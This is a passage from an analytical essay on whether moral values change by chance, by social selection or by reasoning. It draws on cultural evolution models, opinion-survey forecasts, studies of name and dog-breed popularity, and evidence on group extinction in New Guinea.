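Here N is the number of individuals, and e is about 2.718. A holder of the new norm is 1 + s times as likely to be copied as a holder of the old one, so an s of 0.01 is a 1 per cent advantage and a negative s is a disadvantage. As s approaches zero, P approaches 1/N, the new norm's initial share. The formula assumes that s is small, N stays constant and anyone can copy anyone. N can also be the number of cultures, if cultures copy or replace one another.

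| N | 1% advantage | No advantage | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.1% | About 4 in 100 billion |

The new norm usually fails even when it is better and the population is large. A norm with one holder has more than a one-in-three chance of disappearing in the first generation because nobody copies that person. The success rate is higher among fifty people than among a thousand only because one person in fifty is a larger initial share. Compared with chance alone, the advantage multiplies the odds of success by about twenty among a thousand people and by only 1.6 among fifty. The last column, which matters more for Hanson's worry, shows that a slightly harmful norm essentially never takes over among a thousand people, but among fifty it does so more than half as often as a harmless one.

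The same thing happens when two established norms start with equal shares. If one has a 1 per cent advantage, it wins almost every time in a population of a thousand, 62 per cent of the time in a population of fifty, and 52 per cent of the time in a population of ten.

Chance takes over from selection when an advantage falls below roughly 1/(2N), where N is the population size (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026, *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*). With 200,000 peasant cultures, in line with Hanson's picture of 1700, selection between cultures could in principle have acted on an advantage as small as 0.00025 per cent. With 150 national cultures, the advantage must exceed about a third of one per cent, and with a single culture, selection between cultures is impossible. This supports Hanson's emphasis on variety, but it doesn't show how often cultures actually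 died out or copied their neighbours.

The formula gives the same answer whatever makes people prefer the new norm. Madsen notes that biases in whom or what people copy are mathematically equivalent to selection, so s could stand for the extra persuasiveness of a good argument. If billions of people weighed arguments independently, a very slight preference for better ones would be enough to overcome chance. But a norm could also have an advantage because it flatters its holders or raises their status. If a sound norm has a 1 per cent advantage over the old one and a flattering norm has 2 per cent, the flattering norm will reliably win in a large population once enough people hold each norm. Competing advantages are then a bigger obstacle to good reasons than chance is.

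Small advantages also work slowly. If people copy once a generation, a 1 per cent advantage takes about 23,000 years to carry a norm from 1 per cent of a large population to 99 per cent. For a norm to go from 10 to 90 per cent in a century, its holders would have to be about three times as likely to be copied as everyone else. If a large population reverses its values that quickly, neither a slight advantage nor luck among independent people can explain it.

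The formula fits family size badly because it assumes that the population size, N, stays constant. Billiard and Alvergne give contraception as an example of a cultural trait that changes the size of the population it spreads through. Joshi and colleagues model genetic variants with this effect and find that a variant that enlarges the population can have much better prospects than the standard formula implies, especially if the growth begins while the variant is still rare. The formula may therefore underestimate the chances of a norm favoring large families.

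### How billions of people can behave like a hundred

All of these calculations count independent individuals, and real people are not independent. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, adapt a concept from genetics to deal with this. The effective size of a population is the size of an idealized, randomly copying population in which chance would work equally fast. If the total population is constant, it is

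effective size = (N − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in how many people copy each person. Under purely random copying this variance is about 1, so the effective size is about N. It falls when a few people have many imitators and most have none.

In the simplest case, everyone in each generation learns from the same R randomly chosen people, and the effective size is R. If a thousand people all learn from fifty, a new norm that has a 1 per cent advantage and starts with one of the thousand succeeds about 0.16 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent by chance. The advantage makes the norm 1.6 times as likely to succeed, as it does in a population of fifty. In Deffner and colleagues' simulations, networks with a few very well-connected people have the same kind of effect.

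This is one way for chance to matter in a civilization of billions, but the first table shows how concentrated influence would have to be. If a million people independently set the moral tone, chance would move values by only about one point in ten thousand years. With ten thousand such people, values would move by ten points, and with a hundred, one norm would usually take over. Concentration this extreme exists in biology. Deffner and colleagues cite an estimate that the genetic effective size of humanity is around 10,000, possibly because of population crashes in the distant past.

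A civilization could also consist of a few cultures that each move as a block, as conformity makes them do on shared norms. Jansson models conformity by raising the number of people who hold each option to a power greater than one, so that people copy common options disproportionately often. If the power is 1.5 and 10 per cent of people hold a norm, only about 3.6 per cent of the next generation will copy it. To keep its 10 per cent, the norm would need to be three times as attractive as its rival, so a 1 per cent advantage would be far too small. Conformity thus protects an established norm within a culture from both chance and slightly better arguments for a rival.

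Which norm becomes established can still depend on luck. Jansson describes an experiment in which people chose new songs with or without seeing what others had chosen. When they could see others' choices, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict. Luck also matters between whole cultures if there are few of them. If 100 to 200 national cultures copied one another's norms at random once a generation, it would take 5,000 to 10,000 years on average until all of them had a norm that came from a single culture, which is about as long as the reflection MacAskill imagines.

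Splitting a civilization into more cultures would help selection between them, but making each one very small would strengthen chance relative to selection within it. Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants*, note that chance in small, isolated groups can favour variants merely because they are present. Hanson's peasant villages, with about a thousand people each, were probably large enough to avoid the worst of this, since chance would outweigh only advantages below about 0.05 per cent.

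The remaining way for chance to be strong is through events that hit everyone at once. Deffner and colleagues imagine a population of a thousand that fell to ten people ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size is only about 92, although they add that culture may recover from such a crash faster than genes do. A cultural equivalent might be a generation that learns its morals from a handful of survivors, or from a single government's schools.

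Shared shocks can move a population's average values without anyone dying. Suppose that a war or a famous film nudges everyone's values, and that the random changes in any two people's values have a correlation of just 0.01. In a very large population, the average then moves about as much as the average of a hundred people whose values change independently, because averaging cancels only the part of each person's change that isn't shared. Hanson worries about millions of people drawing the same lesson from a few films, songs and historical events, which fits this case well.

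Nobody knows how close the present world is to any of these cases. Deffner and colleagues know of no method for estimating effective size in complex cultural systems, and they stress that it can differ between traits. For example, a society might take its sexual morals from a few celebrities and its ideas about fairness from millions of parents. Effective size can even exceed the number of people when they learn mostly within overlapping local clusters, because nobody then has much more influence than anyone else, and rare variants survive in some clusters. Hanson thinks elites have merged into one world culture, which would lower effective size, but his evidence is not enough to estimate it even to within a factor of a thousand.

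### A walk with and without an anchor

If shared shocks or a few leaders do move a civilization's values, how far could those values go? Billiard and Alvergne recount that the founders of the field showed that when selection is weak, cultural change is approximately the sum of a directed part and a random part. A random walk with a pull towards some point has the same two parts and is easier to follow.

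Suppose a number represents one of the civilization's values, such as the weight people give to strangers' interests. The correct number is 0, and the civilization starts there. Each century, a random step with a typical size of 0.1 moves the number up or down. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between the results are meaningful. Without an anchor, the typical distance from the start after n centuries is 0.1 × √n. An anchor at 0 removes 5 per cent of the accumulated distance each century before the next random step. The final column shows the results with an equally strong anchor wrongly placed at 2.

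| Time | No anchor | 5% pull towards 0 | 5% pull towards 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 years | 1.0 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 1 million years | 10 | 0.32 | 2.0 |

All entries are typical distances from the correct value. Over a thousand years, a correct anchor makes little difference because there is little drift to correct. By ten thousand years, it has cut the distance by two-thirds. After that, the anchor's pull balances the random steps and the distance stops growing, whereas without an anchor it keeps growing indefinitely.

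Weaker anchors take longer to have a noticeable effect. With a pull of 1 per cent per century, the typical distance is 0.66 after ten thousand years and never exceeds about 0.71. With a pull of 0.1 per cent, the distance is 0.95 after ten thousand years, hardly better than with no anchor, though it would eventually level off at about 2.2. These figures help specify what "strongly enough" means in the premise that nothing corrects values strongly enough once competition ends. For a reflection of ten thousand years, it means a pull of about 1 per cent per century or more. With steps of this size, a reflection of a few centuries would hardly need an anchor, and a very weak one would be enough for a reflection of a million years.

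The misplaced anchor does more harm than noise for about the first forty thousand years, which covers many of the proposed lengths for the long reflection. After that, the free walk typically ends up further from the correct value. Averaging across separate civilizations also reduces the error from noise, but not the error from an anchor they share. If a hundred civilizations each wandered at random for ten thousand years, their average would typically be off by only 0.1, and some of them would still be close to the correct value. If all hundred had the same misplaced anchor, their average would be off by 2, and their agreement would falsely reassure them.

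A steady pull can arise without anyone wanting it. Billiard and Alvergne describe a model of craftsmen who copy objects by eye and can't see differences smaller than about 3 per cent. Their errors are proportional to the object's size and average out to zero, but the smallest objects are copied most accurately, and over time the objects tend to shrink. Hanson's predicted return to human nature is a pull of this general kind, since it moves every society in the same direction. Whether this is a misplaced anchor depends on whether human nature leads towards correct values.

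### The objection that people think

The psychologist Liane Gabora (2018) argues in *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* that models built on selection are the wrong starting point for culture. Natural selection, she says, explains adaptation because it sorts variants that arose more or less at random. It explains less when the variants are aimed at a goal from the beginning. People plan, reason and combine ideas to create cultural variants, so most of the explanation should lie in how minds produce them. She also argues that genetic models work only because organisms don't pass on most of what they acquire in life, whereas everything in culture is acquired and can be passed on.

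Gabora considers the second argument the stronger one. She grants that selection might still filter ideas that people had generated deliberately, and that researchers have demonstrated drift in human culture. *Meme and Variations* (Gabora, 1995) describes her early computer model, which contains both thinking and drift. A hundred simulated agents each try to find a good way of moving six body parts. Eight of the 729 possible actions are tied for best. The agents can imitate their neighbours, imagine how well an action would work before trying it, and form rules of thumb such as "more movement is better". Each of these abilities speeds up improvement, and without invention no agent ever moves. But among equally good actions, the society still settles on some and loses others by chance.

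Another reply to Gabora is that thinking by individuals doesn't always give the population a direction. Madsen points out that if some people prefer novelty and others conformity, their choices can cancel out and produce a pattern that looks like random copying. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) takes the middle position that cultural variation is directed in several ways but that this doesn't invalidate the theory of cultural evolution. Mesoudi (2021), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, similarly distinguishes between some variants gradually winning out over others and people's minds transforming what they pass on in a particular direction.

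If Gabora is right about where variants come from, the models change in at least two ways. First, a good idea can start with many people instead of one. If fifty people in a thousand independently think of a norm with a 1 per cent advantage, its chance of taking over is 63 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if only one person thinks of it. Second, the steps of the random walk have an average direction, because people tend to invent and alter norms in ways that make sense to them. Both changes make chance less important and could considerably increase the influence of reasons.

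They could also help shared mistakes. The fifty people may all have thought of the norm because the same bias made it attractive to them. In Gabora's simulation, the agents' thinking reliably improves their behaviour because the program scores each action and the agents learn from the scores. People can recognize a better drawing in much the same way. Segovia Martín and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of eight people drew pictures for one another to guess. The participants mostly kept to their own drawings but switched when they saw a better one, so quality had a clear effect even in a small group. People arguing about how many children to have, or how much strangers matter, get no such score, and their thinking could move the whole civilization towards 2 as easily as towards 0.

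## Whether recorded changes in values look random

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, outlines a test of whether values wander at random. He imagines twenty-six values, each of which a society can hold at any strength from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8, and another at −0.3 because its members think people should favour their own race. If values follow a random walk, no score is hard to leave, and any trend is temporary, with other societies moving the opposite way. If societies make moral progress, they tend to move towards the correct scores and stay near them. For example, if the correct score for racial equality is +0.8, societies near that score should stay near it, and a society at −0.6 should gradually move up, with some setbacks.

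Because the scale has ends, a society at +1 can only move down, so random steps alone will tend to bring extreme values back towards the middle. A culture that glorified conquest and later cares less about it is therefore only weak evidence of a magnet. Better evidence would be a society that settles away from the middle and returns to that position after straying.

Schwitzgebel would like a survey of moral values across many cultures and several centuries, or even millennia, but admits it would be hard to do well. The best existing data are records of names and dog breeds from the past century and opinion surveys from the past few decades.

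### Why a random walk looks like progress

People usually judge the past by present values, and by that standard even a random walk looks like progress. Suppose a value moves one unit at each step and is equally likely to go up or down. Its typical distance from today's position is √100, or 10 units, a hundred steps before the present, 7.1 units at fifty steps, and 5 at twenty-five. A historian who measures moral quality by closeness to today's values will therefore find that past societies gradually improved.

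The improvement will also seem to speed up. Between 100 and 75 steps before the present, the typical distance shrinks by only 1.3 units, but over the last 25 steps it shrinks by 5. A single value may not follow this pattern closely, because it can cross today's position several times, but many values together follow it better. If Schwitzgebel's twenty-six values moved independently, their combined distance from the present would be within about 14 per cent of its typical size about two-thirds of the time. People at the end of the walk would therefore see past values moving fairly smoothly, and faster and faster, towards their own.

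Researchers can avoid the illusion by choosing a standard that doesn't depend on where values ended up. They can check whether the direction of change in one period predicts the direction in the next, which it can't do in a random walk. They can also check whether separate societies move the same way on the same issues, though societies that copy one another aren't independent cases.

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues from this kind of consistency that moral change is evidence of objective moral truth. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, Huemer lists war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage, colonization and other issues on which opinion has moved the same way in almost every country, and concludes, "This is not a random walk." Hanson agrees that the recent trends are steady but thinks this counts against Huemer. A perfectly rational person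 who expects to be more confident of something tomorrow should already be more confident today, so their opinions would change unpredictably as new information came in. A steady trend therefore suggests that something other than learning is responsible.

This is a good argument about an ideal reasoner, but it does not carry over easily to a population. Suppose a sound argument persuades one in fifty of the remaining doubters each year. Average opinion will move toward its conclusion for decades, and an observer could predict this trend even though no individual doubter could have predicted their own change of mind. A steady trend is therefore compatible with learning that spreads slowly, as well as with Hanson's own explanation that values change as societies get richer.

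### Names and dog breeds

Randomness is easiest to look for in copied traits with little at stake. In 2004, the anthropologist Alexander Bentley and his colleagues Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan argued that random copying could explain the popularity of some cultural variants. Segovia Martín and colleagues cite their paper for baby names, pottery decorations and patents. When people copy at random and occasionally invent something, a few variants become very common and many stay rare. The evidence for random copying was that all three sets of data had this pattern.

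Random copying also implies that obscure variants will keep becoming popular by luck. According to Bentley et al. (2007), turnover in a list of the most popular variants should then depend on the list's length and the amount of innovation, but not on population size. They found regular turnover in American charts of music, first names and dog breeds during the twentieth century. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn) reports that the model also fitted fifty years of changes in breed popularity, except that some breeds had much larger swings than it could explain.

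Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, followed individual names from year to year. Their American data covered 245 million people and began in 1935. They estimated how fast names at each level of popularity tended to grow or shrink. If parents copied at random, the average growth rate would be the same at every level. Names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4 per cent a year, while names given to more than one in 100 declined by 1.6 per cent a year, which was clearly inconsistent with random copying. Names in France, Norway and the Netherlands followed a similar pattern. In all four countries, names tended to stop growing when they reached between 8 and 32 births per 10,000, even though the largest population was nearly seventy times the smallest.

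Names also differed in their appeal. Biblical names did better than others at every level of popularity. They made up nearly 40 per cent of the most common group of names but only 2 per cent of the rarest.

For dogs, Newberry and Plotkin used the American Kennel Club's registrations from 1926 to 2005, which cover more than 50 million animals and 153 breeds. The rarest breeds grew by an average of 16 per cent a year, and the most common slowly declined. But popularity alone could not explain the booms and busts, because a rising breed and a falling breed can be equally popular at a given moment but have different prospects. A simulation in which owners preferred newer breeds produced similar booms and busts. It matched the registrations only when the advantage of novelty rose by about 1 per cent a year, so that each breed gradually lost ground to later arrivals.

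This looks a lot like fashion, though the data don't show whether owners wanted status. The simulation also illustrates the effective population size discussed earlier. It treated about 1.4 million registrations a year as only 50,000 independent choices, which makes chance almost thirty times as strong as it would be if each registration were an independent choice.

The earlier studies failed to reject random copying in the same kind of data because they looked at how popularity was distributed across variants and not at how each variant's popularity changed. Different processes can produce almost the same distribution. A good fit to random copying also does not show that individuals choose without reasons, since different people's preferences can cancel out.

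Random copying can also look non-random in historical data. Madsen simulated random copying and then pooled the results over long periods, as happens when broken pots from many decades end up in one layer of soil. Standard tests then often rejected random copying, even though nothing else was going on. Schwitzgebel's test would face the same problem if it were run on moral writings grouped by century.

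### Which moral opinions gain ground

Names and breeds have been easy to study partly because they matter so little. The most direct evidence on moral opinions comes from Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and colleagues. Their moral argument theory distinguishes individualizing arguments, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, from binding arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. They assume that individualizing arguments matter to almost everyone, while binding ones matter mainly to conservatives. An opinion that people can defend with individualizing arguments should therefore win converts on both sides of politics and spread.

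In 2019 the group tested this on 74 issues in the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that opinions more strongly connected to fairness and harm were more likely to gain support and gained it faster. Strimling gives the example of same-sex marriage, which people defend on grounds of fairness and oppose on grounds of authority and purity. He says that opinion on active euthanasia has changed more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

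To measure these connections, the researchers show people a list of general arguments, such as that someone is denied their rights. Participants mark the arguments that support their own opinion, and then those that an opponent would use. To calculate an opinion's argument advantage, the researchers take the share of participants who choose an individualizing argument for that opinion, subtract the share who choose the same argument for the opposite opinion, and average the differences over all individualizing arguments. The result can range from −1 to 1. Vartanova and colleagues, in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, found that the scores hardly depend on who rates the arguments, and that even people on opposite sides of an issue largely agree about which arguments belong to which side.

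In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) compared three forecasts. One assumed that opinion would stay where it was, which is the best guess if changes have no predictable direction. Another extended each opinion's past trend, and the third used argument advantage. They first checked how well each method would have predicted opinion on 63 issues in 2018 from data up to 2010. Then they registered forecasts for the next survey before its results came out. The errors below are square roots of the average squared errors.

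| Forecast | Error, 2010 to 2018 | Error, 2018 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.7 percentage points | 5.7 points |
| Past trend continues | 5.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Argument advantage | 4.5 points | 5.4 points |

The first column slightly overstates the theory's accuracy, because the researchers measured the arguments years after 2010. The second column shows a real forecast, in which argument advantage predicted better than the assumption of no change, by a small but statistically significant margin. It predicted the right direction for 68 per cent of the 60 opinions in the new survey, which is better than guessing. However, the opinions fall into only 21 themes, so they are not 60 independent tests.

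The new survey was also an unusually hard test of the theory. The pandemic moved it online, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had just changed many opinions about the police, racism and political extremism. When the researchers left out 14 opinions connected with these events, the theory correctly predicted the direction of change 76 per cent of the time, though they had not planned this analysis. A single event can evidently change opinions more than several years of argument. Over decades the effects of such events might cancel out, as the researchers expect, or they might add up to a random walk.

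Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues later extended the test to the rest of the world in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025). They used international surveys that began in the 1980s to estimate how opinion had changed on 33 issues in 94 societies, and they measured argument advantages with 965 participants in the United States and Greece. The correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about two-fifths of the variation between issues. The table shows the change for some of the issues. A figure of 1.9 means that the odds of acceptance (the number of people who accept something divided by the number who reject it) were multiplied by 1.9 each decade.

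| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.9 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.8 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.4 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.7 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | × 1.3 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | × 0.8 |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 0.00 | × 1.4 |
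| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.2 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | × 0.7 |

The study approximates parts of Schwitzgebel's test. On the 25 issues with enough data, change in the earlier part of the record correlated at 0.66 with change in the later part. The researchers also split the societies at random into two groups 300 times, and the changes in the two groups always correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95. Independent random walks would not produce this agreement, but shared shocks might if they reached most countries and kept pushing values in the same direction.

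Some of the changes are also too fast to be explained by chance or a slight advantage. At the global rate, the ratio of people who accept homosexuality to people who reject it grows about fivefold in a twenty-five-year generation, far faster than the 1 per cent advantages in the earlier models would produce. The trend doesn't look much like the fashion in names and dog breeds either. Newberry and Plotkin found that common names lost ground because they were common, whereas acceptance of homosexuality has kept growing in countries where most people already accept it. A moral fashion might still reverse after a longer time, particularly if conformity protects majority beliefs.

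The theory fails most clearly on immigrants' rights. Individualizing arguments strongly favour equal rights for legal immigrants, but support has fallen. Strimling and colleagues suggest that as migration increased, people worried more about its social and economic effects. They may be right, in which case circumstances can outweigh such arguments for years.

### Good reasons or a taste in reasons

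If arguments help decide which opinions spread, that seems to support Ord's hope that people improve their morals by thinking and talking. The support is limited because argument advantage measures what kind of argument people use, not whether it is sound, so a false claim that a practice harms children counts as much as a true one.

The group's mathematical model shows where the direction comes from. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the argument advantage, *q* the share of liberals in the population, and *m* the share of everyone who holds the opinion. The size of the advantage is *a*, between 0 and 1, and *k* is a small number that reflects how often people hear arguments and change their minds. In each step,

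change in *l* = *k* [*a*(1 − *l*)*m* − (1 − *a*)(*l* − *m*)]

change in *c* = *kq*(*l* − *c*)

Suppose half of each group holds the opinion at first. Liberals begin to move towards it because they often dismiss the arguments against it. Conservatives find the arguments on both sides equally persuasive, so they don't move at first. Once more liberals hold the opinion, conservatives hear it defended more often and follow. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues conclude in *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology* that conservatives are constantly catching up because liberals refuse to be influenced by certain kinds of argument.

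If there are no liberals, *q* is zero and opinion doesn't change. If the group that dismisses some arguments cared only about authority and purity, the same equations would move the whole society in the opposite direction. In the model, then, the trend comes from a difference in which arguments people will listen to. The equations would be the same whether the society was discovering that fairness matters more than purity or simply contained many people who don't care about purity.

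Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested whether people respond this way by giving 375 people moral arguments about nine issues. Individualizing arguments were generally more persuasive, especially to liberals, although earlier experiments had mixed results. Strimling calls this a "built-in moral tilt" in public debate in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, used two American surveys with about 22,000 respondents in total and found that the link between discussing politics often and holding liberal opinions differed between liberals and conservatives. This fits the idea that the two groups respond to different arguments, but people who enjoy political discussion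 probably differ from others in many ways.

The best reason to think the tilt is more than one culture's taste is that concern for harm and fairness is so widespread. In every society for which Strimling and colleagues had data, people relied more on these individualizing considerations than on binding ones. A consideration that almost everyone accepts seems a better guide than one only some people accept. Still, this preference varied a lot between societies, and where it was stronger, opinion moved faster towards the advantaged side. Universal agreement could also come from a shared evolutionary history, in which case Street's argument about distorted starting points would apply to it.

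The kinds of reasons people prefer may also change. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* proposes that norms change when people shift their priorities between individualizing concerns, such as harm and fairness, and binding concerns. If priorities have shifted towards harm and fairness, they could shift back, and moral change would reverse direction without anyone finding a mistake in the old arguments.

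People who agree that harm matters can also disagree about who is harmed. Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper reporting twelve studies of this. Liberals and conservatives made different assumptions about whether the environment, marginalized groups, powerful people and sacred things are especially vulnerable. These assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the categories Strimling's theory relies on. So a society could keep its concern for harm for ten thousand years while its idea of who counts as a victim changed greatly.

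Some people may choose their arguments after choosing a side. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports that Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found that people often use arguments about harm strategically in debates about women's bodies. If people pick whatever argument sounds most persuasive, the side that is already winning may get better at sounding fair and humane. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested the theory's assumption that argument advantages stay the same over time. Measuring the arguments in newspapers from before opinion changed would help show whether the advantage in arguments or the change in opinion came first.

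### Security, wealth and divergence

A trend can also have a cause that involves no arguments. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed that people who worry about survival care most about economic stability and physical safety, and that as a society grows prosperous and secure, its people come to care more about self-expression, individual rights and the environment. Christian Welzel later used the term "emancipative values" for attitudes that favour individual freedom from the group, such as tolerance of divorce. *Emancipating Sexuality* uses the World Values Survey to compare these values across 81 to 93 societies, and finds that the values were still rising in the survey's 2011–2014 wave.

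Hanson uses a similar explanation against Huemer in *Testing Moral Progress*. He says that one of the two main ways national values differ is closely related to national wealth, and that an unusual jump in a country's wealth brings an unusual jump in these values. Within a country, though, people who hold the values more strongly are not richer on average. So if wealth changes values, it seems to do so across whole societies. Buchanan and Powell's account of safety and inclusive morality would fit this pattern.

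Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that national values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022. If wealth had the same effect everywhere, values should have become more alike as poor countries caught up. They analysed 406,185 responses to the World Values Survey from 76 countries. For each of 40 values, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread increased for 27 values. It rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality can be justified, 61 per cent for euthanasia, and 42 per cent for the importance of teaching children obedience. These were among the largest changes, but the average effect across all values was small.

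The survey has added countries over time, which could make the world look more diverse without any country changing. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis on 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values diverged between the first two decades but not clearly between the last two, so the divergence seems to have slowed.

Australia and Pakistan show how far values could diverge. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who thought obedience was an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. In Canada and Hong Kong, which both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020, values moved in the same direction but at different speeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the belief that homosexuality can be justified rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29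 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, which widened the gap between them by half.

Countries whose values are diverging may therefore still end up with the same values. Suppose two countries follow the same path thirty years apart, and acceptance of homosexuality grows in both at the global rate. When 10 per cent of people in the leading country accept it, the gap between the countries is about 8 percentage points. The gap widens to 45 points, then shrinks to 8 again by the time the slower country reaches 90 per cent. Forty years of surveys could easily cover only the period when the gap is widening. But a time lag can't explain why Pakistan moved in the opposite direction, or why average support for the most divergent emancipative values stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa.

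Random walks would also make countries diverge, since nothing would keep their values close, but the details don't fit that explanation well. Divergence was strongest for emancipative values, countries with similar incomes had similar values, and neighbouring countries became more alike. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that wealth may encourage different values in different regions, with rich Western countries becoming more permissive while others use their new influence to reaffirm their traditions. In Schwitzgebel's terms, there may be several magnets. A civilization that merged into one culture before it reflected might be drawn to only one of them, and which one could depend on which region was dominant at the time.

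### A profession with time to think

Academic philosophers are a very small example of protected reflection. Many have secure jobs and spend their careers on questions that are never tested in practice. In the PhilPapers surveys, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 56 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism in 2009 and about 62 per cent in 2020. In the best-known version of the trolley problem, the share who would turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five fell from about 68 to 63 per cent. No general theory of right and wrong had majority support in either year.

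The later survey invited many more philosophers and made it easier to choose several answers, so differences of a few points may not mean much. Eleven years is also a very short period. The surveys show no sign of rapid convergence, and their small changes look nothing like the booms and busts in dog breeds. Professional reflection may do little to anchor philosophers' views, or disagreement may persist because departments hire people with different starting points. Philosophers also compete for jobs and reputation and live in societies whose opinions are changing, so even this group is not very well protected from social influence.

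### Direction without correctness

The surveys are strong evidence that moral opinions in recent decades have not moved like independent random walks. Past trends helped to predict later ones, different groups of societies changed in similar ways, and the arguments people associate with an opinion predicted, to some extent, the direction in which it moved.

Values could still change randomly over longer periods. Forty years is less than half a per cent of ten thousand, and whatever now gives opinion its direction could itself drift. If people's idea of a victim changed every few centuries, each survey would show steady trends, but over thousands of years the trends would go in many directions. The records also come from countries that still compete with and copy one another, so they can't show what would happen to values in a civilization without rivals.

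Another limit of Schwitzgebel's test is that societies could pass every part of it while being pulled towards the wrong values. In a reply to Schwitzgebel, the philosopher François Kammerer suggests that history might have an arc because capitalism favours certain values, whether or not they are right. In the earlier model of a drifting value, an anchor at the wrong place produced just as steady a trend as an anchor at the correct one. Societies pulled towards the wrong place would also resist leaving it and return after straying, as the test requires.

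The global surveys record changes that few people would call moral discoveries. In the sixteen countries with data, the odds of accepting that people may keep money they find rose by about 40 per cent per decade, almost the same as the rise for divorce. Acceptance of parents beating their children also grew in a sample of thirty-five countries. Someone who counts the growing tolerance of divorce as progress needs a reason other than the direction of the trend for treating these changes differently.

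## Whether competition kept the values of earlier societies on course

Hanson's first premise is that competition used to remove shared values that served people badly. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that a peasant culture that went astray was "quickly replaced by neighbors". Peasant villages left few records of their norms, so the best evidence on how quickly such replacement happened comes from small societies whose wars anthropologists have reconstructed.

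### How often groups died out in New Guinea

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected such evidence for the highlands of New Guinea, where farming communities fought one another constantly before colonial governments arrived. They could estimate how often groups went extinct in five populations, and the rates ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent per generation. Richerson and Boyd (1997), in *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality*, put the long-run rate for the whole area at probably 10 to 20 per cent. Among the Mae Enga, 18 per cent of clans disappeared every twenty-five years. Peter Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports an estimate that 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died in war.

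A clan typically went extinct by losing a war, after which most of its members fled to other clans where they had relatives. Massacres were rare. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) point out that this would undermine selection on genes, because refugees carry the losers' genes into the winning groups. A group's customs can survive such mixing better, because newcomers tend to conform to their hosts. New groups formed when large, successful groups split, so they inherited the customs of successful groups.

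From these rates, Soltis and his co-authors calculated that a rare custom that helped groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. A simple model shows what such an estimate depends on. Suppose that 15 per cent of groups without the custom die out in each twenty-five-year generation, that groups with it die out less often, and that surviving groups split to replace those that died out. The table shows how long the custom takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of groups if nobody copies it.

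| Extinction rate of groups with the custom | Time to go from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0% per generation | 700 years |
| 7.5% | 1,300 years |
| 12% | 3,200 years |
| 14% | 9,400 years |

In this model, a custom spreads in under a thousand years only if it almost guarantees a group's survival. Few customs can matter that much, since groups also die out because of bad harvests, bad luck and the size of their neighbours. The New Guinea records don't show how much any custom mattered. Richerson and Boyd say there is plenty of evidence that groups differed culturally, but little evidence that the differences lasted or were directly connected with extinction. So Soltis and his colleagues showed that groups died out often enough for selection to work, but not that customs decided which groups died out.

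Clearer evidence comes from southern Sudan, where the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples, had different customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. Richerson and colleagues cite the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who traced how the Nuer customs held together larger tribes, which could send more men to fight. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and assimilated many of the Dinka they defeated. A difference in a shared norm could therefore have a large effect within about a century.

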